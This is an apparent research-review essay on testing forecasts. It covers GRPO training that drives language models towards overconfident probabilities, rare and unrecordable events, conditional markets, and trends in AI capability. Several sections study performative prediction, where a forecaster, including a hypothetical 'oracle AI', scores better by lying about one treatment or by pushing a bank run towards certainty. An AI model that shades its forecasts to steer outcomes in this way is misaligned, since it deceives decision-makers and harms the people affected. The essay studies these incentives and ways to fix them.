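In the Oxford master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much this noise matters. Levy trained a small language model in three ways on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the first, the model's reward depended on how close it came to the correct answer. In the second, Levy replaced the correct answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so an answer of 40 became 100 with a probability of 40 percent and 0 otherwise. In the third, the model got a reward only for writing its answer in the right format.

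After 512 examples, the share of correct answers was about 0.75 with the true answers, 0.65 with the coin flips and 0.675 with no information about the answers. Levy concluded that the noise usually made training on single outcomes worse than giving no feedback on the answers.

The evidence for harm is weak. The coin-flip result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.025, which is as large as its shortfall from training on format alone. In one of two earlier runs, it came closer to the result with true answers. The measure is also harsh for a forecaster, since an answer of 41 counts as wrong when the correct answer is 40. The much larger gap between coin flips and true answers is harder to dismiss, but in a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy wrote that a flaw in the training method weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

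### How a proper score came to reward overconfidence

The flaw is in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason. For each question, GRPO compares a group of answers from the same model. It strengthens or weakens each answer according to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all questions on the same scale. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this causes extreme overconfidence when the answers depend on chance, though it is usually thought to be harmless in mathematics.

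Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 percent and the model makes two forecasts, 70 and 80 percent. If the event happens, the higher forecast has the better Brier score by 0.05. If it does not, the lower one is better by 0.15. On average the lower forecast is better by 0.01, as it should be with a proper score. But with only two forecasts, each score is always one standard deviation from their average, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the better forecast's advantage the same size every time. The higher forecast scores better 70 percent of the time, so training moves the model towards 80 percent. The same then happens between 80 and 90 percent.

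The problem remains with larger groups. When a model's forecasts are all close to some value f and the true probability is q, the average push without the division is proportional to q − f, so it is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. With the division, the average push is proportional to 2q − 1, which does not depend on the forecast. Forecasts therefore drift towards 100 percent for any event with a true probability above 50 percent, and towards zero for any event below it.

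Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own known probability. The forecaster was a very simple program that chose a whole percentage from 1 to 99 for each category and was trained only on single outcomes. With standard GRPO, its forecasts ended up at 1 or 99 percent, and its average calibration error was 0.24. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the error was 0.002. Two other training methods that do not use this division also kept the error below 0.01. All four versions were on the right side of 50 percent equally often, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

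The result also held when a language model predicted the outcomes of real experiments. Bereket and Leskovec trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. On genes it had not seen in training, the calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods.

These experiments show that, under favourable conditions, a learner can recover true probabilities from single outcomes. The artificial questions provided about 500 outcomes for each probability, and the program had information about which questions belonged together. Levy's model received 512 different problems and had to infer what they had in common.

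The flaw could account for some of Levy's result. With coin flips as targets, it would push an answer of 60 towards 100 and an answer of 40 towards 0. With the true answers as targets, chance plays no part, so the division does not change which answer training favours. The gap between 0.65 and 0.75 therefore combines the effects of the noise and the flaw, and only a rerun without the division could separate them. The flaw is a less natural explanation for another of Levy's failures, in which models trained on the outcomes of real questions ended up answering 50 percent to every question.

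### Market prices as a substitute

Since the true probability of a real event is unknown, Levy next used market prices as targets. Levy trained models on the 512 most-traded questions on Polymarket, each with a short news summary. Training reduced the smallest model's average cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement with the market, from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had 1.5 billion parameters. Models two to five times larger improved to about the same level, which suggests that the short summaries limited them all.

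But Levy measured agreement with the market, not with outcomes. The models had learned to imitate the market's opinion on questions like those in the training set, which doesn't show whether they could correct it. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that whether prices or outcomes are the better target for training forecasters depends on how many similar cases there are. A US presidential election has few comparable cases, so the market price is a better estimate of the probability than the single outcome. For events that recur often, the luck in the outcomes averages out. If the true probability is about 50 percent and market prices are five percentage points too high for every event of that kind, the average outcome becomes a better estimate than the price after about 100 events. It would also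 be hard to train a model to outperform the market using prices alone, so the paper recommends using both prices and outcomes.

### Training on real outcomes

Despite the noise, training on real outcomes has improved forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on Polymarket questions and a larger set of automatically generated ones. They used each question only once, in chronological order. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions, giving it news headlines published before each forecast.

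| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and the market. Part of the improvement may have come from averaging, since the trained model's score is for seven forecasts combined. The best single model trained only on the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199. The market's score shows that at least 0.039 of the trained model's remaining loss could have been avoided with information available at the time.

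Turtel and colleagues had independently found the problem with GRPO. After standard training without extra safeguards, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0 or 100 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100. Removing the division cut that share to 8 percent, but the model then sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence or wrote nonsense. They added penalties for both faults and for answers without an explanation.

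Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, reduced the noise by using open-ended questions instead of yes-or-no ones. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question may still be right half the time, and training then strengthens the bad reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer on an open-ended question, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. The researchers generated about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters, also without the division. For each question, the model gave one answer and estimated the probability that it was correct.

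The model became more accurate and better calibrated on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets that it had not seen in training. Its Brier score was better than that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model. For a second model, performance kept improving as the training set grew. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time, because a correct guess at low confidence earned very little. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4 percent. This added reward does not depend on the stated probability, so the model has the same incentive as before to state that probability honestly.

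These tests were backtests, and leaked answers are a particular danger in training. When Chandak and colleagues left in questions whose wording gave away the answer, training made the model worse at forecasting. Writing the questions from news reports may also have made them easier, since asking who will become prime minister implies that somebody will.

More recent work also trains on outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses proper scoring rules, and *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day and updates its model as the answers arrive. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small model outperformed every leading model in the test, including Claude Opus 4.5, after one pass through about 2,100 questions. When it had to rely on its own research, without seeing the market price, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.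 These results are strong evidence against the view that single outcomes are too noisy to learn from. Levy's failures probably reflect the small number of examples, the small models and the flaw in GRPO more than a general limit.

Better forecasts do not necessarily come from better reasoning, however. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model based on a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If an event with a 10 percent chance happens, training strengthens the arguments that made it seem likely. Bereket and Leskovec also caution that their model's calibrated forecasts do not show that its written reasoning handled uncertainty rigorously.

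### From simulated worlds to the real one

The main evidence on whether skill in simulated worlds carries over to real events comes from comparing rankings. Lee and colleagues found that their ranking of models correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard and 0.86 with that of Prophet Arena, which scores forecasts on live market questions, but only 0.37 with their own institute's ForecastBench.

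The two high correlations may partly reflect general capability, because more capable models tend to do better at almost everything. After adjusting for general capability, the three correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The low figure for ForecastBench is also uncertain, because only 17 of the 24 models had scores there, the three most capable ones were missing, and the remaining scores were close together. The rankings therefore don't establish whether ForecastBench-Sim measures forecasting skill or mostly general ability.

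A second piece of evidence is that models made the same error in both settings. If a model's 75th percentiles are calibrated, outcomes should exceed them at most 25 percent of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded them 56 percent of the time on average. When Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded them 82 percent of the time. This suggests that a simulation can reveal real weaknesses. But the quantities in FreeCiv grew rapidly after the forecasts, and measles cases probably did too after the start of a season. The models may tend to underestimate growth, which would not matter for most questions about elections or court rulings.

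Replaying a game cannot show how predictable the real world is, however many replays are run, because the replays measure the noise that the programmers put into Micropolis or FreeCiv. Changing the rate of tornadoes, for example, would change the true probabilities. The rules of these games also stay fixed, while real forecasters have to allow for new technologies, new laws and actors nobody had thought of. Both games are public and probably appear in the models' training data, so a model may have learned rules from that data that a forecaster in a new situation would have to discover. Lee and colleagues suggest hiding some rules to test whether models can infer them.

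They also suggest training models on simulated worlds, where the reward could depend on the true probability, so the luck of single outcomes wouldn't affect it. A model trained this way might learn how to reason about uncertainty, or it might learn only how often events happen in the simulation, such as disasters in the city-building game Micropolis. To find out, a tester would have to score the model on real questions, each with a single outcome.

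## What if the event is rare, final, conditional or changed by the forecast?

Even a live test with well-written questions can give little or misleading evidence. The event may almost never happen, or may leave nobody to record it. The question may depend on a condition that is never met, or the forecast may change the outcome.

### Rare events

Suppose an event has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs an event-free record long enough to make this chance at most 5 percent, so

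n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Ruling out an annual probability above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 years without the event, or about 4,700 years if the event happens once in that period. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but on these assumptions those 81 years rule out only annual probabilities above 3.6 percent.

A tester can sometimes observe many places instead of many years. For example, 300 similar dams provide 3,000 dam-years of evidence in a decade. But if one earthquake could destroy many of them, their failures are correlated and the evidence is weaker. A danger from new technology has no long record, and its probability will probably change while one accumulates.

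Comparing two forecasters is no quicker. If one gives an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10,000, each event-free year favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.0009. The evidence reaches 20 to 1 in its favour after about 3,300 such years. Until the event happens, the lowest forecast has the best score, even if it is far too low. If the true annual probability is 1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 years will pass without the event. A forecaster who said zero every year will then score better than one who correctly said 1 percent.

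The choice of scoring rule determines how much errors in small probabilities matter. The table gives the excess scores for three errors.

| Forecast | True probability | Excess Brier score | Excess logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0362 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The Brier score gives all three errors about the same penalty, because it depends only on the difference between the forecast and the truth. But an insurer who relied on the first forecast would charge 100 times too much, and one who relied on the second would probably go bankrupt. The logarithmic score penalises the first error about 47 times as much as the third, and the second about 180 times as much as the third.

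However, a better scoring rule doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. Lee and colleagues could measure how much models overestimated rare events only because they had replayed each simulated world 1,000 times.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster, and if they judge them only then, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015, but the official's sentence, by then reduced to two years, stood.

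Suppose a town has a 5 percent chance of a flood each year. An honest forecaster says 5 percent every year, and an alarmist says 90 percent. In flood years, the alarmist's Brier score is better, at 0.01 against the honest forecaster's 0.90. Over all years, the alarmist's expected score is far worse, at 0.77 against 0.05.

The same thing happens with quantities. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecasts only on such days, even perfectly calibrated forecasts will look too low, because those are the days when demand was unexpectedly high.

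Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations to show how large the effect can be. Each observation was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, the base-rate forecaster knew only the overall distribution, and the "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives their continuous ranked probability scores (lower is better).

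| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5 percent only | All observations, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Base rate | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5 percent of observations. This happens only when noise is a large enough part of the outcome. When the predictable part dominated, the perfect forecaster was also best on the extreme observations. The problem is therefore most serious for quantities that are hard to predict.

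Giving extreme outcomes more weight does not solve the problem of testing forecasts of rare events, because it rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of those outcomes. If the true density is g(y) and a tester multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the forecast with the best expected score is a density proportional to w(y)g(y). If disasters get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0, forecasters score best by giving disaster a probability of 1, even when it is rare.

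The last column of the table shows a method that works. The tester can restrict the continuous ranked probability score to high thresholds z, but must score the forecasts for every day, including ordinary ones:

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where F is the forecast distribution. Because the weight depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome, the score remains proper. It is also safe to select cases by the forecast, for example by checking how often floods followed forecasts above 50 percent.

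This restores the correct ranking, but the perfect forecaster now scores only slightly better than the base rate (0.018 versus 0.019). Focusing on extremes also didn't make it easier to detect the better forecast. When Lerch and colleagues compared the true distribution with a slightly wrong one, the ordinary logarithmic score was at least competitive with the weighted scores, and much more powerful for some thresholds.

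### The far tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast can be completely wrong about the tail, where the most extreme outcomes lie, and still have an expected score as close as we like to that of the true distribution. This holds for every proper scoring rule, provided that the possible forecasts include one with a heavier tail than the true distribution.

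The proof mixes the true distribution with a very small share of the heavier-tailed one. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible score. But far enough into the tail, the heavier-tailed component dominates, however small its share.

Suppose a country's annual storm losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 billion. A forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 99.9 percent and gives the other 0.1 percent to a distribution with the same mean, in which the chance of a loss above x billion dollars is 1/(1 + x)². The forecast probability of a loss above $20 billion is then about 1,100 times too high, and the ratio grows at higher losses. Yet the forecast's expected continuous ranked probability score is only about $26 worse than the true distribution's score of $500 million.

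With unlimited data, a tester could tell these two forecasts apart, because the true distribution still has the better expected score. But the theorem shows that a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee a nearly correct tail. Brehmer and Strokorb note that this problem is less severe for less extreme features, such as a high percentile. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning for AI models that forecast whole distributions, and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

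Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using a whole collection of scores doesn't avoid the problem. They propose checking two things directly:

- Occurrence: the outcome should exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply. If forecasts give an average chance of 2 percent that daily rainfall will exceed 50 mm, this should happen on about 200 of 10,000 days.
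- Severity: when the outcome does exceed the threshold, it should do so by the amounts forecast. If a forecast implies that rainfall above 50 mm has an even chance of exceeding 60 mm, about half of such cases should exceed 60 mm.

Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who makes every extreme outcome ten times too likely can pass the severity check, which uses only extreme days, but will fail the occurrence check. Another forecaster might predict the right number of extreme days but expect them at the wrong times, passing the occurrence check but underestimating how severe the extremes are.

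Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. Real data run out long before that. A century of rainfall records is enough to check forecasts of rain above a level exceeded ten times a year, but gives little evidence about a once-in-1,000-years flood. To forecast such a flood, we have to assume that the pattern seen at lower levels continues.

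### Events that nobody could record

If humanity becomes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Suppose 1,000 worlds like ours each have a 10 percent chance of extinction this century. In every world, one forecaster says 10 percent and another says zero.

| Worlds | Brier score for saying 10% | Brier score for saying 0% |
|---|---|---|
| About 900 where people survive | 0.01 | 0 |
| About 100 where they do not | 0.81 | 1 |
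| Average over all worlds | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecaster does better on average, but only the first row can be recorded, so every tester who exists will find that the forecaster who said zero was more accurate.

A forecast of extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so the recorded Brier score for a forecast f is always f², whatever the true probability. Forecasting zero therefore gives the best score, even for someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, which means the Brier score is no longer proper. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, in which only the cases with a disaster count. In a tournament on existential risk, the people who give extinction the highest probability will get the worst recorded scores on that question. Waiting longer does not help, since surviving testers will always find that extinction never happened when it was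 forecast at 10 percent.

Using past survival to set an upper limit on the risk introduces the same bias. If the annual probability of extinction is 1 in 1,000, about 5 percent of worlds survive for 3,000 years. People in those worlds who applied the earlier formula would conclude that the annual probability is below 1 in 1,000, and they would all be wrong. The formula fails in only 5 percent of the worlds that began with this risk, but those are the only worlds with anyone left to use it after 3,000 years.

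Philosophers disagree about how strongly our survival so far suggests that the risk is low. Some treat it as ordinary evidence, because survival is more probable if the risk is low. Others object that nobody could have observed the alternative. Even on the first view, a century of survival favours a forecast of 1 percent risk per century over a forecast of 10 percent by only 1.1 to 1.

Events that are less final can cause a milder version of the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that journalists stop writing about a company when it shuts down, so a program that generates questions from later news reports is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue after it closed. The resulting test contains too few failures, so it favours forecasters who underestimate the risk of bankruptcy.

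### "If it happens" and "if we do it"

People often want forecasts of what would follow from each of several choices. For example, Tesla's board could set up one market on the company's share price if it fires Elon Musk and another on the price if it keeps him. Once the board decides, everyone who bet in the market for the rejected option gets their money back. The economist Robin Hanson proposed making decisions with such markets, a system he called futarchy.

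A forecaster may predict the share price both if the board keeps Musk and if it removes him, but the outcome can test only one of those predictions. If the board keeps him, nobody will learn what the price would have been without him. Two forecasters who agree about the price with Musk but disagree about the price without him will then get the same score.

Even the forecasts that resolve may not answer the board's question. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal*, a 2024 post by the LessWrong user philh, distinguishes what happens in worlds where an event B occurs from what would happen if someone made B occur. Statisticians write the probability of an outcome A as P(A | B) in the first case and P(A | do(B)) in the second.

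In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight gives the example of a US president deciding whether to declare a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Suppose the president is equally likely to be aggressive or cautious, and the zone itself has no effect on the risk of nuclear war. An aggressive president has an 80 percent chance of declaring the zone and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. For a cautious president, the chances are 20 percent and 2 percent.

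If we learn that the president has declared the zone, the president is probably aggressive, and the probability of war is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

If there is no zone, the probability is 3.6 percent. Both forecasts are correct, and outcomes from many such crises would confirm them. But declaring the zone for some unrelated reason would leave the risk unchanged at 6 percent. Anyone who used the two forecasts to decide whether to declare the zone would wrongly conclude that it more than doubles the danger. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, has a similar example in which the risk of a nuclear attack is 1/3 after one election result and 1/4 after the other, although the election has no effect on it.

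The decision-maker could promise to follow the markets, so that traders learn nothing about the decision-maker's character from the choice. Dynomight argues that prices would still be misleading, because the choice would reveal what other traders know. Suppose the decision-maker will flip whichever of two coins has the higher market price. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails.

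If traders expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, they should pay almost $1 for a contract that pays $1 if B lands heads. If B always lands heads, they win $1, and if it always lands tails, the contract's price collapses, nobody flips the coin and the traders get their money back. When a user of the prediction site Manifold set up such a market, the price of coin B rose to 90 percent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

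This makes the price a poor forecast, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If the truth about coin B comes out in time, the market will flip B when it is sure to land heads and A otherwise, which is the best possible policy. If the truth stays hidden, anyone who pays more than 59 cents for B and sees it flipped will lose money on average. A commenter on Dynomight's essay argues that even if the prices of unlikely options are wrong, the market may still pick the right option. Hanson had warned in 2013 that decision-makers' private information could distort prices, and he titled his reply *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

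### Forecasters who steer the decision

A forecaster may also have a reason to mislead the decision-maker. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example that we can imagine as a hospital choosing between two treatments. Patients have a 50 percent chance of recovery with treatment A and a 25 percent chance with treatment B, and the hospital uses whichever treatment has the higher forecast chance of recovery.

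| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment used | Patients who recover | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by lying about A, but the lie halves the number of patients who recover. Lying improves the score because results with B are easier to predict. The hospital never uses A, so the forecaster's record will contain only well-calibrated forecasts about B.

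One remedy is to choose the treatment at random some of the time, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes for prediction markets. The hospital could give 90 percent of patients the recommended treatment and 10 percent the other, then divide each patient's score by the probability of the treatment they received. Both treatments then count equally towards the expected total, whichever one the hospital recommends. The honest forecaster's expected total is 0.44 and the liar's is 0.53. Randomising also removes the confusion between P(A | B) and P(A | do(B)), because chance alone determines who gets which treatment. However, one patient in ten receives the treatment that appears to be worse, and multiplying those patients' scores by ten makes the total much noisier.

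Alternatively, the hospital could pay the forecaster according to how many patients recover. The forecaster would then want the hospital to choose A, but would have no reason to say 50 and 25 percent instead of 90 and 10. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score to the payment fixes this if the hospital knows the treatments differ by at least a certain amount.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has two forecasters compete so that one's gain is the other's loss. Neither gains an advantage by steering the decision towards a more predictable outcome, because that helps both equally. In a simple simulated environment, training on this objective made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour the forecasters had already learned.

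In a simulation, a tester can observe what happens under both choices. Lee and colleagues replayed their simulated epidemics with and without a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95 percent, a comparison that would be impossible in a real epidemic.

### Forecasts that change the event

Announcing a forecast can change the outcome even with no decision-maker in between. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, some readers will withdraw their money. The true probability q then depends on the published forecast f. A forecast is a fixed point if it equals the probability that results from announcing it.

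For example, suppose that

q = 0.36 + 0.4f.

The fixed point is 60 percent, because 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. Any other forecast will be wrong once the newspaper publishes it, but 60 percent does not get the best score.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Error term | Noise term | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
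| 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |

The forecaster gets the best score by announcing 80 percent, which is 12 points too high and makes the run more likely. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the error term, but this one can also reduce the noise by pushing the event closer to certainty. Near the fixed point, the reduction in noise outweighs the error, because the error grows only with the square of the distance from that point.

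*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strictly proper score, there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the best forecast. If the relationship between f and q is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the possible range. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. The paper is concerned with "oracle AIs", systems that would only answer questions and might therefore seem safe. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown, in a simpler model, that proper scores can reward manipulation.

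There may also be several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, they are at 10, 60 and 90 percent. A newspaper that forecasts either 10 or 90 percent will be right, with an expected Brier score of 0.09, but a forecast of 90 percent makes a run nine times as likely as a forecast of 10 percent. A newspaper that published such forecasts for many banks would have a record of excellent calibration and apparent skill.

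Some forecasts have no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50 percent therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it, so every forecast is wrong. A forecast can be correct only if it is conditional, predicting a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision, but the tester will still see only one of the two cases. Another option is to forecast only the next week or two, before new policies can have much effect.

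Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for a yes-or-no event, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to the resulting probability if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But under these rules, the same error may cost a forecaster cents at one probability and millions of dollars at another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast and the resulting probability this close.

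A more practical solution is to train the forecaster to match the probability that resulted from its previous forecast, without rewarding it for changing that probability. In the first bank example, a forecast of 100 percent leads to a probability of 76 percent. Using 76 percent as the next forecast leads to 66 percent, and repeating the process gives 63 and eventually 60. Prediction markets can also end up close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to affect the price much.

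With several fixed points, the result of this process depends on where it starts. In the example with three, starting below 60 percent leads to 10 percent, and starting above it leads to 90 percent. The forecaster is honest in both cases, but whether the bank survives may depend on an arbitrary first guess.

A tester could measure how much of a forecaster's accuracy comes from influencing the outcome by keeping a random half of the forecasts secret. Suppose a newspaper forecasts bank runs. If runs follow 90 percent of the published forecasts that gave a 90 percent chance, but only 30 percent of the secret ones that did, the newspaper is mostly causing the runs it predicts.

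## Can forecasts of AI progress be validated by waiting?

Testers can check some forecasts of AI progress within months, while others concern the year 2100. The table starts with the quantities that are easiest to test.

| Quantity | Example | When outcomes arrive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Best score on Epoch AI's index | Several times a year | The trend can break, and the scale can change |
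| Score on one benchmark | Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems | With each major model | Models outgrow the benchmark, and luck in training matters |
| Date of a one-off achievement | First AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Once | One outcome says little about a probability |
| Long-run effect on society | A global catastrophe by 2100 | After decades, if anyone is left to record them | The forecasters' records cover only short-range questions |

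Most people who ask about AI progress care about the last two rows, but nearly all the evidence about forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within a few years.

### A trend that outcomes have tested

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that describing a model's capabilities with one number is an over-simplification. But combining benchmarks helps with forecasting because luck on any one of them matters less.

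Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 models that each held the record when they came out, the last on 9 June 2026. For each later date, it also calculated a range that should contain the next record with 90 percent probability.

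Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The trend line's central estimate for that date is 167.9, with a range of 164.4 to 173.9, so the score was about five months ahead of the trend and at the edge of the range. If the trend still held, only about one record in 20 would be this high. New records had been arriving about seven and a half weeks apart, so we should expect such a result about once every three years.

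If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year after June, the line would have reached 173.7 by 9 November. Assuming scores scatter around either this line or the original one with a standard deviation of 3 points, which roughly matches the width of Epoch AI's range, a score of 174 is about eight times as probable under the doubled pace as under the original one.

But Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index since the forecast, which moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average. Published scores can differ by more than that. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166, while the November brief gives it 169. If Fable 5.2's score is also three points higher than it would have been on the scale used for the forecast, the ratio falls from eight to about 1.1, and the result provides almost no evidence.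 Bogaart and colleagues sensibly call the result "just one data point".

The range also assumes that the line continues. Before reasoning models, the record had risen by only about 6 points a year. Extending that earlier line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, which is 19 points too low. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using older data, estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024. Nobody could have found either break by checking how well the old line fitted the old models.

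A correct forecast of the index may still be a poor guide to what AI can do at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Small differences in the growth rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks models can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

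The difference matters a great deal for forecasts of dates. If a quantity doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow by a factor of G is

t = D log₂ G.

A hundredfold increase in the horizon requires 6.6 doublings, which would take about 27 months at four months each or about 47 months at seven. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would then reach tasks that take a person about seven months of full-time work. The two forecasts differ by 20 months on when AI could complete such a project.

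An error in the starting value shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however far away that date is, and a 10 percent error in the doubling time makes the predicted wait 10 percent too long or too short. A forecaster can correct both errors as new measurements arrive. This sensitivity differs from chaos, in which a small error in the starting state grows exponentially.

However, the correction takes time. After a year, the horizon would be 8 times as long at the faster rate and 3.3 times as long at the slower one. A single measurement may not be enough to distinguish the two rates. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

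Measurements of many models determine the growth rate of time horizons much better than they determine any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. With a doubling time of four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons shifts a forecast date by about five months. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate itself, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

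### When AI speeds up AI research

Both forecasts assume that the doubling time stays constant. It may not, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI adds more labour to the total research effort, which in turn makes AI more capable. If this loop is strong, each doubling will take less time than the one before, but each may take longer if researchers run short of computing power for experiments or the remaining ideas are harder to find.

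The table shows how much this could matter. In every row, the first doubling takes four months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time for two doublings | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.6 months | 20 months |
| The same time | 8.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 8.4 months | 35 months |

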